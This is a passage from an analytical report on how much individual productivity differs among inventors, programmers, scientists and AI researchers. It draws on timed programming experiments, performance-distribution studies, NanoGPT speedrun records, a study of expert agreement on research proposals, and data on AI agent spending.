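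Patenting habits also differ. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva ranked inventors within regions because inventors averaged 4.7 patents in Japan, about 4 in the United States and 3.3 in the other six countries studied. Hoisl (2005) built a measure of inventors' productivity that corrects for changes in patenting habits over time and differences across technical fields. The job-change method attributes a company's habit of patenting everything to the company, but an inventor who files each small improvement separately takes that habit to the next job, where it looks like productivity. Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues checked for this by weighting patents by citations and measuring their breadth and originality, and inventors' performance still persisted from year to year.

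Credit given to managers, and to laboratory heads who are named on every paper, is harder to correct for. Edwin Land, who founded Polaroid, had 535 patents and may have contributed to all of them. A manager who really does improve that many projects is valuable partly because of the position, but a patent count can't distinguish such contributions from routine credit.

The biggest gap in patent data is work that nobody patents. Akcigit and Goldschlag note that many innovations never become patents, and that companies launch many new products without one. Software and AI research are especially likely to be missing. An AI laboratory may publish a better training method in a paper, release it as code, or keep it secret, since a patent would reveal the method to rivals, who could use it undetected in their own data centres. Many productive AI researchers may therefore have no patents. If a laboratory's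 median researcher has none, the ratio of a top researcher's patents to the median's is undefined, because it divides by zero.

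## How much programmers and other skilled workers differ on the same task

Papers and patents come from different projects, so part of the gap between two researchers reflects what each happened to be working on. A timed test removes that part by having several people write the same program and recording how long each one takes. There is also no credit to divide between co-authors, and working for a famous employer doesn't improve the result. Programmers have taken such tests since the 1960s, and the results are directly relevant to the implementation side of AI research.

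### Where the "10x programmer" came from

The belief that some programmers are ten times as productive as others goes back to an experiment that compared two ways of debugging. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) tested whether programmers remove errors faster when they work directly at a computer ("online") or hand in their program and wait for the results ("offline"). Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote two programs. One program, Algebra, evaluated equations that a user typed in. The other, Maze, found the only path through a maze of 400 cells. Each person debugged one program online and the other offline, where results took two hours to come back.

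Programmers debugged faster online, but the differences between them were more striking. Debugging the Algebra program took the slowest programmer 170 hours and the fastest 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. For the Maze program, the ratio was 26 to 1.

Sackman and colleagues drew a conclusion about bad programmers rather than brilliant ones. They remarked that one poor performer could use up as much time or money as 5, 10 or 20 good ones, and they hoped for tests to weed such people out. Their 28-to-1 ratio compares the slowest person with the fastest, so it doesn't show how far the fastest was ahead of the median.

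In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (1999), Prechelt explains why 28:1 is wrong even as a ratio of best to worst. It compares programmers across the online and offline groups, although the recorded hours included time spent waiting for results. Within a single group, the largest ratio was 14. Three of the twelve programmers also ignored the recommended language and wrote in assembly language, which spells out the machine's individual operations. Two of those three were the slowest of all, and without them the ratio drops to 9.5. In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* (2023), Jørgensen compared only people who did the same task in the same environment. That left groups of four or five, in which the slowest took, on average, about 4 times as long as the fastest.

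These problems were publicly known. Lampson (1967) criticised the first report of the experiment, in the same issue of the journal, for not considering what its numbers meant, and Dickey, in *programmer variability* (1981), described how later writers had misread them. The ratio stayed in use despite this, and McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, calls the tenfold difference one of the most replicated results in software engineering.

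### Why best-to-worst ratios mislead

A tenfold difference between the fastest and slowest person is easy to replicate, because that ratio grows with the number of people who take the test. Each extra participant can widen the gap but never narrow it. If working times are log-normal with σ = 0.5, the slowest of 12 people typically takes about 5 times as long as the fastest. The ratio is about 12 among 100 people and about 26 among 1,000, even though σ is the same.

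Prechelt therefore prefers to divide the median time of the slowest quarter of the group by the median time of the fastest quarter, which amounts to comparing the 87.5th percentile with the 12.5th. In the example this ratio is about 3.2 however many people take part, since a larger sample only makes the estimates of the two percentiles more precise. One person who gets stuck for a week hardly affects the ratio.

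Neither ratio compares a top programmer with the median. But in a log-normal distribution, the median is midway on a logarithmic scale between matching percentiles, such as the 10th and 90th, so the top-to-median ratio is the square root of the top-to-bottom ratio. If the 90th percentile is 9 times the 10th, it is 3 times the median. If the best programmer is 10 times as fast as the worst, the best is about 3.2 times as fast as the median.

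### Larger tests

Prechelt pooled 1,491 working times from 614 people, many of them computer science students, on 61 tasks. The slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. The slowest person rarely took more than ten times as long as the fastest, except in tasks that involved writing a new program. Longer tasks did not produce larger differences. If the times are log-normal, a two- to threefold difference between the quarters implies that someone at the 99.9th percentile of speed is 2.5 to 4.4 times as fast as the median.

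Only a few of these experiments made everyone keep working until the program was complete and correct. Prechelt acknowledges that some of the people who finished quickly had done worse work, but adds that this also happens in real software development.

In 1984 DeMarco and Lister had 166 professional developers from 35 organisations do the same task at their own workplaces. Prechelt reports that the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half. Workplaces may explain some of this gap, because DeMarco and Lister claimed that organisations differed almost as much as individuals. That would mean employers mattered more than in the studies of inventors who changed jobs, unless good programmers tend to work at the same places.

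A later experiment by Prechelt, which compared seven programming languages, again shows how much mixing languages can inflate a ratio. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) calculates that the slowest programmer took 105 times as long as the fastest. Among those who used Java the ratio was 17, and between quartiles it was about 2.6. The same analysis finds that the 90th percentile is 3.7 times the median and concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. If those are percentiles of working time, however, the programmer at the 90th percentile is a slow one, who took 3.7 times as long as the median programmer.

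### The same person on ten tasks

A test with one task can't distinguish a good programmer from one who had a good day. Nichols (2020), in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, used records from a training course in which 494 people each wrote the same ten programs in C. Most were professionals, with 3.7 years' experience on average. In an interview for Changelog's *The 10x developer myth*, Nichols described the programs as an afternoon's work for a reasonably experienced person. The hardest involved inverting a matrix, and the course supplied the algorithm.

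Among the 494 people, the slowest took up to 55 times as long as the fastest on a single program, and 17 times as long over all ten programs. By the square-root rule, the fastest person over all ten was about 4 times as fast as the median. The middle half of the group stayed within a factor of about two.

Nichols also ranked everyone from 1 to 494 on each program, and the gap between a person's best and worst rank averaged 249 places. All but 12 people beat the average time at least once, though a few very slow people made this easier by raising the average. Nichols attributes about half of the variation to differences between people and half to variation within the same person. In *The End of the Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, he concludes that it does not appear that some programmers are inherently far better than others.

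Jørgensen reanalysed the same records using the logarithm of productivity, defined as one divided by the time taken, and estimated the within-person share at 37%. The share was 36% for 20 experienced professionals who did five longer tasks. Logarithms give less weight to extremely slow attempts, which may explain why the 37% estimate is lower than Nichols's.

Nichols calls the variation within each person's results day-to-day variation, but some of it may come from people being better at some programs than others. Each person wrote each program only once, so a poor result could reflect either a bad day or a program that didn't suit that person.

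The table uses Jørgensen's variances to estimate how far a top programmer is ahead of the median, both on one task and in lasting skill. It assumes log-normal distributions.

| | σ | 90th percentile ÷ median | 99th ÷ median | 99.9th ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 494 course participants, one task | 0.59 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 494 course participants, lasting difference | 0.47 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
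| 20 professionals, one task | 0.45 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 20 professionals, lasting difference | 0.36 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The single-task rows agree well with the observed times. For the course participants, the log-normal curve predicts that the 90th percentile is 4.6 times as productive as the 10th, and the actual ratio averaged 4.5. The last column is much less certain, because a group of 494 has only about five people above the 99th percentile and a group of 20 usually has none. Nichols also pointed out that there is a limit to how fast anyone can finish such a program, but not to how slowly.

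A manager with several results for each programmer can compare their productivity more reliably than Nichols suggests. Nichols advises managers not to rank programmers by individual productivity, arguing that the measurements are mostly noise. In Jørgensen's analysis, lasting differences between people have a variance of 0.22, while variation within one person's results has a variance of 0.13 for a single program and 0.013 for an average over ten. Lasting differences therefore explain 63% of the variance in a single result and 94% of the variance in the ten-program average.

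### When most people fail

All these ratios come from tasks that nearly everyone could finish. Jørgensen also studied how 100 professionals at two Eastern European companies did on five short Java tasks. Only 15 produced an acceptable solution to the hardest one. Those 15 worked at similar speeds, with the 90th percentile only 1.26 times as productive as the 10th.

The main difference on that task was between the 15 programmers who solved it and the 85, including the median programmer, who didn't. A ratio of working times can't express that difference. The number of median programmers needed to match one who succeeded depends on how often a median programmer would succeed over repeated attempts, and on whether anyone could recognise the good solution. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 of them would have about an even chance of producing at least one solution. But even a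 thousand might produce none if they all failed for the same reason.

Leaving out the failures, as studies of working time usually must, can therefore make people look more alike precisely where skill matters most.

### Records from companies

Company records show larger gaps than tests do. Jørgensen describes a 2012 study by Bryan of almost 200 programmers who worked on the same application over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and the top programmer completed 8.3%, more than 16 times an equal share. In Jørgensen's tests, the top fifth would produce about 40% of the output if everyone worked for the same amount of time.

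Some of Bryan's programmers did not work on the application full time, which widens the gap in tasks completed regardless of skill. As with Lotka's chemists, the totals may also partly reflect how long people stayed. On the other hand, real work lets skilled programmers take on problems that a test would never include.

Comparisons between teams are even harder to interpret. Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development* reports that the Excel team wrote about 13,000 lines of code per person per year, while the team behind Lotus's rival spreadsheet wrote 1,500. But by this measure, a team that solves a problem in half as many lines looks half as productive. The ratio also doesn't measure how much individuals differ. *Software Development Is a Team Sport* (2025) argues that a team's productivity is more than the sum of individual measurements, partly because teamwork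 keeps people from working toward conflicting goals.

The largest recent data set comes from Stanford researchers who analysed commits, the batches of changes that programmers add to shared code. The team obtained private code from hundreds of companies and data on more than 50,000 engineers, according to 404 Media's *Are Overemployed ‘Ghost Engineers’ Making Six Figures to Do Nothing?* Yegor Denisov-Blanch, one of the researchers, announced that about 9.5% of the engineers were "ghost engineers" who did virtually nothing.

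Ghost engineers were defined as those who performed at less than a tenth of the median. This tenfold gap is below the median, so it is not evidence of how far the best engineers are above it. It is also far larger than the gap in timed tests, where the median participant is about twice as productive as one at the 10th percentile. The measure therefore probably reflects whether engineers write code at all, as well as how well they write it.

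Denisov-Blanch's team used an algorithm to estimate the work in each commit, based on questions such as how many hours the code would take to write and how easy it would be to maintain. This is better than counting lines, but an engineer who spends the month designing a system, reviewing colleagues' code or tracing a fault to a single wrong character will still get a low estimate. When the claim spread, the team had published only a few graphs, so outsiders couldn't check how often this happened.

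### Other skilled jobs

Programmers don't seem unusual among skilled workers. Daniel and Todd summarise a 1990 meta-analysis by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, which found that output varies more in more complex jobs. The standard deviation of output was 32% of the mean in medium-complexity jobs, and about 1.5 times that, or about 48%, in jobs such as attorney or physician.

Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch reported that output in the complex jobs did not follow a bell curve, but they did not report what shape it followed. If it were log-normal with the same spread, σ would be 0.46 and the 99.9th percentile would be 4.1 times the median, almost the same as for lasting differences among the course participants. A bell curve with that spread would put the 99.9th percentile at 2.5 times the median.

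Personnel psychologists have argued about the shape of this distribution for years. Many used to assume a bell curve, and some imposed one by telling supervisors to fit their ratings to it or by dropping unusually productive employees from the data. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) excluded supervisors' ratings and collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They concluded that individual performance follows a power law.

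O'Boyle and Aguinis compared how well a power law and a bell curve fitted the output of 490,185 researchers in 54 fields. The power law fitted better in every field, with an average misfit of about 24,000, compared with 44 trillion for the bell curve. They measured misfit by squaring the difference between the actual and expected number of people at each level of output, then dividing by the expected number. Under a bell curve, almost nobody would have an extremely high count, so a few prolific researchers can produce a misfit in the trillions. This is good evidence against the bell curve but weak evidence for a power law, because the study compared only those two shapes.

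They also counted only researchers with at least one paper in one of their field's five leading journals, which left out most of the lower part of the distribution.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett responded in 2014, and part of the disagreement is about what "performance" means. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley write in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017) that they define it by results, while Beck and colleagues define it by how people behave at work. Two salespeople can handle their customers equally well and still end the year with very different sales. Daniel and Todd cite the 2014 response as part of the evidence that performance can look heavy-tailed or light-tailed depending on how it is measured. Results matter more to a laboratory that wants to know what one more researcher would add, but they also contain more luck.

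Joo and colleagues then compared seven curves instead of two, on 229 samples covering about 625,000 people. They linked each type of curve to a process that could produce it:

- A pure power law would result if a few people had sudden, enormous jumps in output.
- A log-normal would result if past output raised future output in proportion, so that early leads kept growing.
- A curve with an exponential tail would result if some people simply added output at a faster steady rate.
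- A symmetric curve such as the bell curve would result if something, such as a fixed pace of work, kept people similar.

Exponential tails fit best in 75% of the samples. In a plain exponential distribution, the 99th percentile is 6.6 times the median, about the same as in a power law with exponent 2. But the best person in a million is only 20 times the median, compared with 707 times for the power law.

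Daniel and Todd give these studies little weight. They consider the broad conclusion obvious (the shape of the distribution depends on the job and the measure), and they doubt the statistical methods behind the more specific claims. Jørgensen's use of the same method on 21 programming tasks illustrates the difficulty. A log-normal fit best on ten tasks and a power law with an exponential cutoff on another ten, but six of those ten were ties, decided by a rule favouring less flexible curves. The shape of a curve also doesn't prove which process produced it. Jørgensen looked for one such process, early leads that keep growing, and found no sign that differences between programmers widened with experience.

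### What timed tasks leave out

A timed test gives everyone the same specification, so it can't measure skill at deciding what to build. ACCU's *Testing Testing 1 2* (2020) points out that someone who writes useless programs faster than anybody else has zero productivity. Such tests leave out research taste, which is a serious omission when comparing researchers.

Routine tasks also leave little room for an unexpected solution. *the 10x developer is not myth* (2013) argues that the best programmers have ideas that would never occur to average ones, and asks whether ten average detectives would solve a crime before Sherlock Holmes. The comparison isn't evidence, since Holmes is fictional. But the Java task that 85 of 100 professionals failed shows that this kind of difference can occur even in a short exercise.

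Measures of speed can also miss the damage a fast programmer does. *10x developers* (2019) describes an imaginary programmer called Yohan, who impresses managers by delivering quickly while his colleagues spend all their time repairing what he leaves behind. Yohan would rank first on speed even if the team would do better without him. Sackman's experiment had the same weakness, because it checked whether each program passed a set of tests but not how well the programmer had written it. An afternoon's exercise barely tests a programmer's skill at avoiding mistakes that only surface months later.

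Tests usually have people work alone, so they don't count the help people give others. If a programmer spends a morning helping three colleagues with a problem, the benefit shows up in the colleagues' output. Guzdial, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accepts that programmers may differ by a factor of 5 or 10, but denies that five mediocre programmers could replace a very good one. He cites Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. So if one programmer produces five times as much as another on a timed task, it may take many more than five programmers like the second to replace the first.

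Claims of far larger ratios are usually about value, not the amount of work done. Daniel and Todd trace the best known, that a top engineer is worth 300 times an average one, to a remark in the *Wall Street Journal* by a Google executive, whom Guzdial names as Alan Eustace. The remark was an opinion about what engineers are worth to a company, not based on any measurement of their output. Daniel and Todd also found an unsourced claim in a Netflix presentation that the best people in creative work are ten times better than average. The measured figure closest to a 100-fold difference is the ratio of 105 from Prechelt's comparison of programming languages, but it compares the fastest person with the slowest and pools results from seven languages.

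A 300-fold difference in value could still come from a small difference in skill, because of the superstar effect.

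## What has been measured among AI researchers

No public study compares the output of median and top researchers at a leading AI laboratory. Such a study would need records of who proposed which experiments and how much each one improved the next model, and laboratories keep that information from rivals. Even outsiders given access can publish little of it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was allowed to see Anthropic's internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

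Some surveys have asked laboratory staff to guess how many median researchers one top researcher is worth. The existing measurements cover either people outside the leading laboratories or something other than output.

### People on the same task

METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human testers take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains the latest ratings, published in November. The human times also contain some information about how much the testers differ.

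In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that the ratings would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as testers typically differ from each other. Doubling every human time would double every rating, so testers apparently differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the same task. If that is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, σ is 0.83, and a tester at the 90th percentile of speed is 2.9 times as fast as the median. The corresponding figure for a single program in Nichols's course was 2.1.

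This is a rough estimate of how people differ on one task, and part of the difference is probably luck. It also leaves out failures, because METR averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises the ratings by 28 to 47%, and suspects that stronger testers worked on the harder tasks. Either problem could make the gap between good and ordinary testers look smaller than it is.

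The length of a test can also affect who scores higher. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from 2024, the AI agents of that time scored higher than human experts when both had little time, and lower when both had a lot (METR, 2026). The ranking of two people could also reverse with more time, so a one-day test would miss an advantage that takes weeks to show.

### A contest to train a model faster

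The best public data on individual contributions to AI research comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every model must reach the same standard of text prediction, using the same hardware (eight H100 chips). Each new record builds on the code of the previous one. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

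METR calculated that the top 10 of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speedup. Those ten therefore contributed an average of 9% each, about 25 times the average of 0.36% for the other 28. The median contributor is among those 28.

Keller Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), the contest's public repository, lists the people behind each record, so each person's share of the first 20 improvements can be calculated. Together, these improvements cut the time from 45 minutes to 2.9. The calculation below uses logarithms, so that going from 40 minutes to 20 counts as much as going from 4 to 2, and splits each improvement equally among the people listed.

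Ten people share the credit. Jordan, who runs the repository, gets 44%, the next three people get 40% between them, and the other six share 16%. The median share is 3.7%, so Jordan's share is about 12 times the median. With full credit for every record that names Jordan, Jordan's share rises to 64%.

Neither 12 nor 25 is a good estimate of how much these people differ in ability. Nobody recorded how many hours most of them worked, and someone who spends a year on the contest will usually contribute more than someone who spends a weekend.

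Arriving early also helped a great deal. METR estimates that a 1% speedup cost about $200 of labour before January 2025 and about $2,500 afterwards, so an hour's work produced roughly 12 times as much speedup early on. Most of the early records applied techniques that other researchers had already published. METR estimates that applying a published technique took about two hours of work per 1% of speedup, and that developing an original idea took about eight times as long.

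The two prolific contributors whom METR interviewed stand out much more by number of records than by speedup. Together they set 25 of the 82 records (30%) but produced only 12% of the speedup. They averaged nearly six times the mean number of records per entrant (2.2), but a little over twice the mean speedup. All six records that METR discussed with them date from the later period, when no single record improved the time by more than 8%.

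Even with the same people, an hour's work varied enormously in what it achieved. The interviewed contributors estimated their hours on those six records:

| Record | Hours of work | Speedup | Speedup per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 25 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 38 | 16 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 43 | 5 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 46 | 40 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 53 | 28 | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 58 | 28 | 3.1% | 1.1% |

The most efficient of these records gained 14 times as much per hour as the least efficient, although only two people were involved. One record took about three days of trying some 30 ideas, one of which worked. A contributor with a single record could easily look brilliant or mediocre by chance.

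The contest records also leave out people who tried and failed. METR (2026) warned in an earlier analysis, from April, that the records show only the ideas that worked. If most people who attempt a record never set one, the median output is zero and the ratio of top to median output is undefined, as it can be for patents.

The reduction in time is also an imperfect measure of a contribution's value. The third record introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, and cut the time by 21%. The twelfth record cut it by 30%, mainly by switching to a newly released software library. But Muon has probably mattered far more to the field, since developers went on to use it in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

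METR rated the originality of each record and found that shallow and moderate ideas produced about a 21-fold speedup, out of a 31-fold total at the time. Because speedups multiply, the deeper ideas contributed only a further factor of about 1.5. A contest in which known techniques work this well may understate the advantage of researchers who are unusually good at finding new ones.

Compute was less of a constraint than in a laboratory. The two interviewed contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and one told METR that the bottleneck was ideas. When an experiment costs a few dollars, a researcher with ordinary taste can try 30 ideas and keep the best. Choosing which ideas to test matters more at a laboratory where a single experiment can use millions of dollars of compute.

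### Whether experts agree on good research

Research taste is harder to compare when researchers disagree about which ideas are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. The answer key was based on the judgements of ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience.

The researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. An AI model had written the proposals, in groups of three that answered the same question. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

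Before the discussions, researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement between researchers from different pairs rose to 68%, but only for judgements the researcher reported making with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then built their test from 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of an experienced researcher's accuracy.

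The 77% measures agreement with another person, who may also be wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under these assumptions, 77% agreement means each researcher is right 87% of the time, compared with 62% of the time for 53% agreement.

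A researcher with perfect taste would match only 87% of the answer key, because the other 13% of its answers would be wrong. That score would be 10 percentage points higher than a typical researcher's.

A test with 92 pairs can barely detect a gap of that size. Two typical researchers with the same taste, judging the same pairs, would differ by 10 points or more about one time in 20. To have a good chance of telling a perfect researcher from a typical one, the test would need a little over 100 pairs if they were independent, and more than that here because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals. Smaller differences in taste would take many more pairs to detect.

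Agreement with colleagues may also be the wrong thing to reward. If an exceptional researcher sees promise in an idea that most colleagues dismiss, a test based on colleagues' opinions counts that judgement as an error. Only the results of the research could show who was right.

Baig and colleagues went through transcripts of the discussions to find out why people disagreed:

- In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations.
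- In 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility.
- In 17% one of them had misread the proposal.
- In 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work.

Unclear proposals and other reasons made up the rest. Experiments could settle the disagreements about facts, and a researcher who was right about them more often would have better taste in a fairly objective sense. But no experiment can show how much novelty is worth relative to feasibility, so there may be no single correct way to rank researchers who disagree about that.

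The low agreement doesn't show that researchers have equally good taste. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, whereas a researcher choosing a real project can think for weeks. All the proposals came from the same AI model and had passed several rounds of selection, so many may have been about equally good. When Baig and colleagues looked only at pairs of proposals that addressed the same question and that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, agreement rose from 68% to 83%, although only 18 pairs qualified.

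Colleagues' opinions can therefore probably distinguish very good taste from poor taste, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a laboratory's best researcher has two or five times the taste of its median researcher. Even an accurate ranking doesn't measure the size of the gaps between researchers. A researcher who picks the better of two proposals 87% of the time could have a large or small advantage over one who picks it 62% of the time, depending on how much more the better proposals are worth.

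### Spending on AI agents

The largest published gap between researchers at a single AI company is in how much they use AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) ranks members of the company's research organisation by their use of AI coding agents. By mid-August, the median member used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, nearly 12 times as much.

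Fortune (2026) attributes the gap to a few people being comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly. That may be right, but spending is an input to research, and a researcher who spends 12 times as much need not produce 12 times as much. According to the investor Tunguz, the median OpenAI researcher spent only $14 a day in late March. If output rose in proportion to spending, the median researcher would have become more than 40 times as productive in under five months.

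Part of the gap probably comes from differences between jobs. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research, from deciding what to work on to keeping large computer clusters running. Someone who writes experiment code all day can hand much of it to agents, and so can delegate more than someone who decides which projects to continue.

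OpenAI classified its agents' work using Epoch AI's list and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. The spending figures therefore reflect very little of the work that depends most on research taste. For example, a researcher who stops a bad project may save the laboratory months while using almost no computing that day.

Agents can also spend a lot of money and achieve very little. When METR ran agents on the NanoGPT contest, with budgets of up to $10,000 each, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, mostly by varying the same few settings, and achieved a speedup of about 1%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 spent money without making any real improvement. Newer models may waste less, but the person in charge still has to notice when an agent isn't making progress. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at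 least one human intervention.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that activity can increase much more than research progress. METR cites a company report that a model called Mythos increased the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged by a factor of 8, and a separate staff estimate that productivity rose about fourfold. METR's later study of Anthropic suggested that AI might be speeding up the company's progress by a factor of two, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The three figures come from different methods and dates, but they get smaller as the measure gets closer to research progress.

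OpenAI's figures don't link what each person spends on agents to what that person achieves, so they can't establish whether heavy users are better researchers. They may be, since people with more good ideas have more for agents to do, and a company might give its best people larger budgets. The same spending pattern would also appear if some people were just more enthusiastic about agents. If heavy users are better researchers, agents could widen the gap in output, because a researcher with good taste can now have many more ideas tested without waiting for colleagues to write the code.

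## How much of the gap is due to the person

An OpenAI researcher who keeps many AI agents running may be unusually able, or may just have a bigger budget. Counts of papers, citations and patents are ambiguous in the same way, because output can be unequal due to skill, luck, early success that makes later success easier, or resources such as money, equipment and assistants. Forecasters need to know how much of the gap skill explains, because an AI system that matched a top researcher's skill wouldn't come with that researcher's reputation or laboratory.

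### Skills that multiply

The physicist William Shockley showed how modest differences in skill could produce very large differences in output. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he counted the papers and patents of staff at several large laboratories and found that the counts roughly followed a log-normal distribution.

Shockley explained the gap by arguing that a researcher must complete about eight steps to publish a paper. They include finding a good problem, making progress on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, writing clearly, learning from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. Someone who always fails at one step publishes nothing, however good they are at the other seven, so the skills multiply. A researcher who is 50% better than a colleague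 at all eight would produce about 26 times as much (1.5 to the eighth power).

How rare such a researcher is depends on whether the skills are correlated. Suppose that being 50% better than the median at any one step puts someone one standard deviation above it on a logarithmic scale. If the eight skills are unrelated, about one in 430 people produces at least 26 times the median, usually by being outstanding at some steps and ordinary at others. If people who are good at one step are equally good at all the others, about one in six does.

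Much smaller differences than that are enough to produce the real gaps among established scientists. With eight unrelated steps, the spread in paper counts among the long-career physicists described earlier would arise if someone one standard deviation above the median at a step were only 23% better at it than the median physicist.

Shockley's argument explains the shape of the distribution, but he didn't measure anyone's skill at the separate steps. Some of the factors he multiplies may not be skills. For example, a supervisor can supply a good problem, a well-funded laboratory can speed up work on it, and luck can affect every step.

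### Luck and lasting differences

If luck varies from paper to paper but ability lasts, comparing many papers by the same person should separate the two. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) did this in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, using the 2,887 physicists just mentioned. They counted each paper's citations over its first ten years and modelled the count as

citations = Q × p

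where Q is a constant for each scientist and p is a random draw for each paper. Everyone draws p from the same log-normal distribution, so a scientist with twice the Q gets, on average, twice the citations per paper.

To estimate Q, Sinatra and colleagues average the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtract 0.92 (the average logarithm of p) and take the exponential of the result. This amounts to dividing the citation count of the scientist's typical paper by 2.5, so a physicist whose typical paper gets 25 citations has a Q of about 10. Because the method averages logarithms, a single hit has little effect. If one of a scientist's 20 papers had received a hundred times as many citations, Q would be only 26% higher.

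Three physicists in the data had each written about 100 papers, but their Q values were 10, 3.3 and 1.5. Their typical papers received about 25, 8 and 4 citations.

For a single paper, luck matters far more than the author. The logarithm of p (luck) has a variance of 0.93 and the logarithm of Q (the author's effect) has a variance of 0.21, so luck explains 82% of the variance in a paper's citations on a logarithmic scale. Over a whole career, most of the luck averages out. The median physicist in the model wrote 28 papers, and over about that many papers, luck explains less than a tenth of the variance in total citations.

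Daniel and Todd calculate that a scientist at the 99.9th percentile of Q has 4.1 times the median Q. That is well below the ratio of 14 for total citations given earlier, mainly because scientists also differ in how many papers they write. The fitted variance is 0.33 for the number of papers and 0.21 for Q, which suggests that the number of papers contributes more to the differences in total citations, although Daniel and Todd attribute them primarily to Q. The two have a correlation of about 0.34, so scientists with a high Q tend to write more papers.

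Other fields seem to leave more room for lasting differences between people. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) fitted the same model to 28 kinds of creative work, including films, music, books and 14 areas of science. Luck explained more than half of the variance in a single work's impact in every one. Among the sciences, its share ranged from 52% in theoretical computer science to about 56% in astronomy, well below the 82% for the long-career physicists.

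Part of this difference may come from how the people studied were selected. The physicists had all stayed in research for at least 20 years, which probably excluded many of the lowest Q values and made the rest look more alike. Short records can also make luck look like ability, because one lucky paper raises their average a lot.

### When the best paper comes

Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their publications. If scientists steadily improved with experience, it would tend to come near the end. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

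Most scientists publish their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their career, but the number of papers they write each year explains this timing. When Sinatra and colleagues kept everyone's publication dates and shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, the scientists' most cited papers still fell at the same ages.

Random timing would occur whether all scientists had the same Q or each had a different Q that never changed, so it doesn't show that all scientists are equally good. The evidence for lasting differences is that some scientists' papers do consistently better than others', which a model that draws all papers from the same lottery can't reproduce. Sinatra and colleagues also estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of 823 careers. For 95% of the scientists, the two estimates differed by no more than luck would produce.

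Papers published after a scientist's biggest success received no more citations, on average, than those published before it. A breakthrough therefore doesn't seem to make someone's later work much better or more popular.

Q may still vary over shorter periods. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) reports that a constant Q captures differences between people but misses how impact changes within a career. A researcher's two most cited papers tend to be close together in their career, which wouldn't happen if each paper were an independent draw. Hot streaks begin at random points in a career, so they are compatible with the random timing of the single best paper.

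### Whether Q measures ability

A scientist could have a high Q for decades because of a famous employer, a popular subfield or a well-known name. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much Q depends on education, institution, gender or the size of the research community. Their mathematics would be the same if Q reflected such things. They found that leaving out any one collaborator had little effect on a scientist's Q, so a single famous co-author can't usually explain a high Q.

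The physicist M. V. Simkin argues that the data can be explained without differences in talent. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021), simulated scientists have equal ability and get most of their citations because other scientists copy references from earlier papers. Scientists who already have many citations are more likely to receive copied ones. Klebanov and Kuvaeva's model, described earlier, could explain why some papers get more citations than others, but Simkin's also explains why several of the most cited papers often have the same author.

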